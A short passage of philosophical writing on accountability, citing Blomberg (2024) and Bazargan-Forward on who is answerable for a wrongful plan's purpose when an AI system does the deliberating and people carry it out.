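Another approach is to look for someone who is accountable for the plan's purpose. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that an agent who deliberates can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of an action that another agent carries out. This view fits the case of a boss who plans a fraud and has an assistant send the letters. It is harder to apply when an AI system did the deliberating, because people may doubt that software is an appropriate target of resentment. The managers and the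 approver can still be accountable for what they knew, the risks they took and the questions they did not ask.
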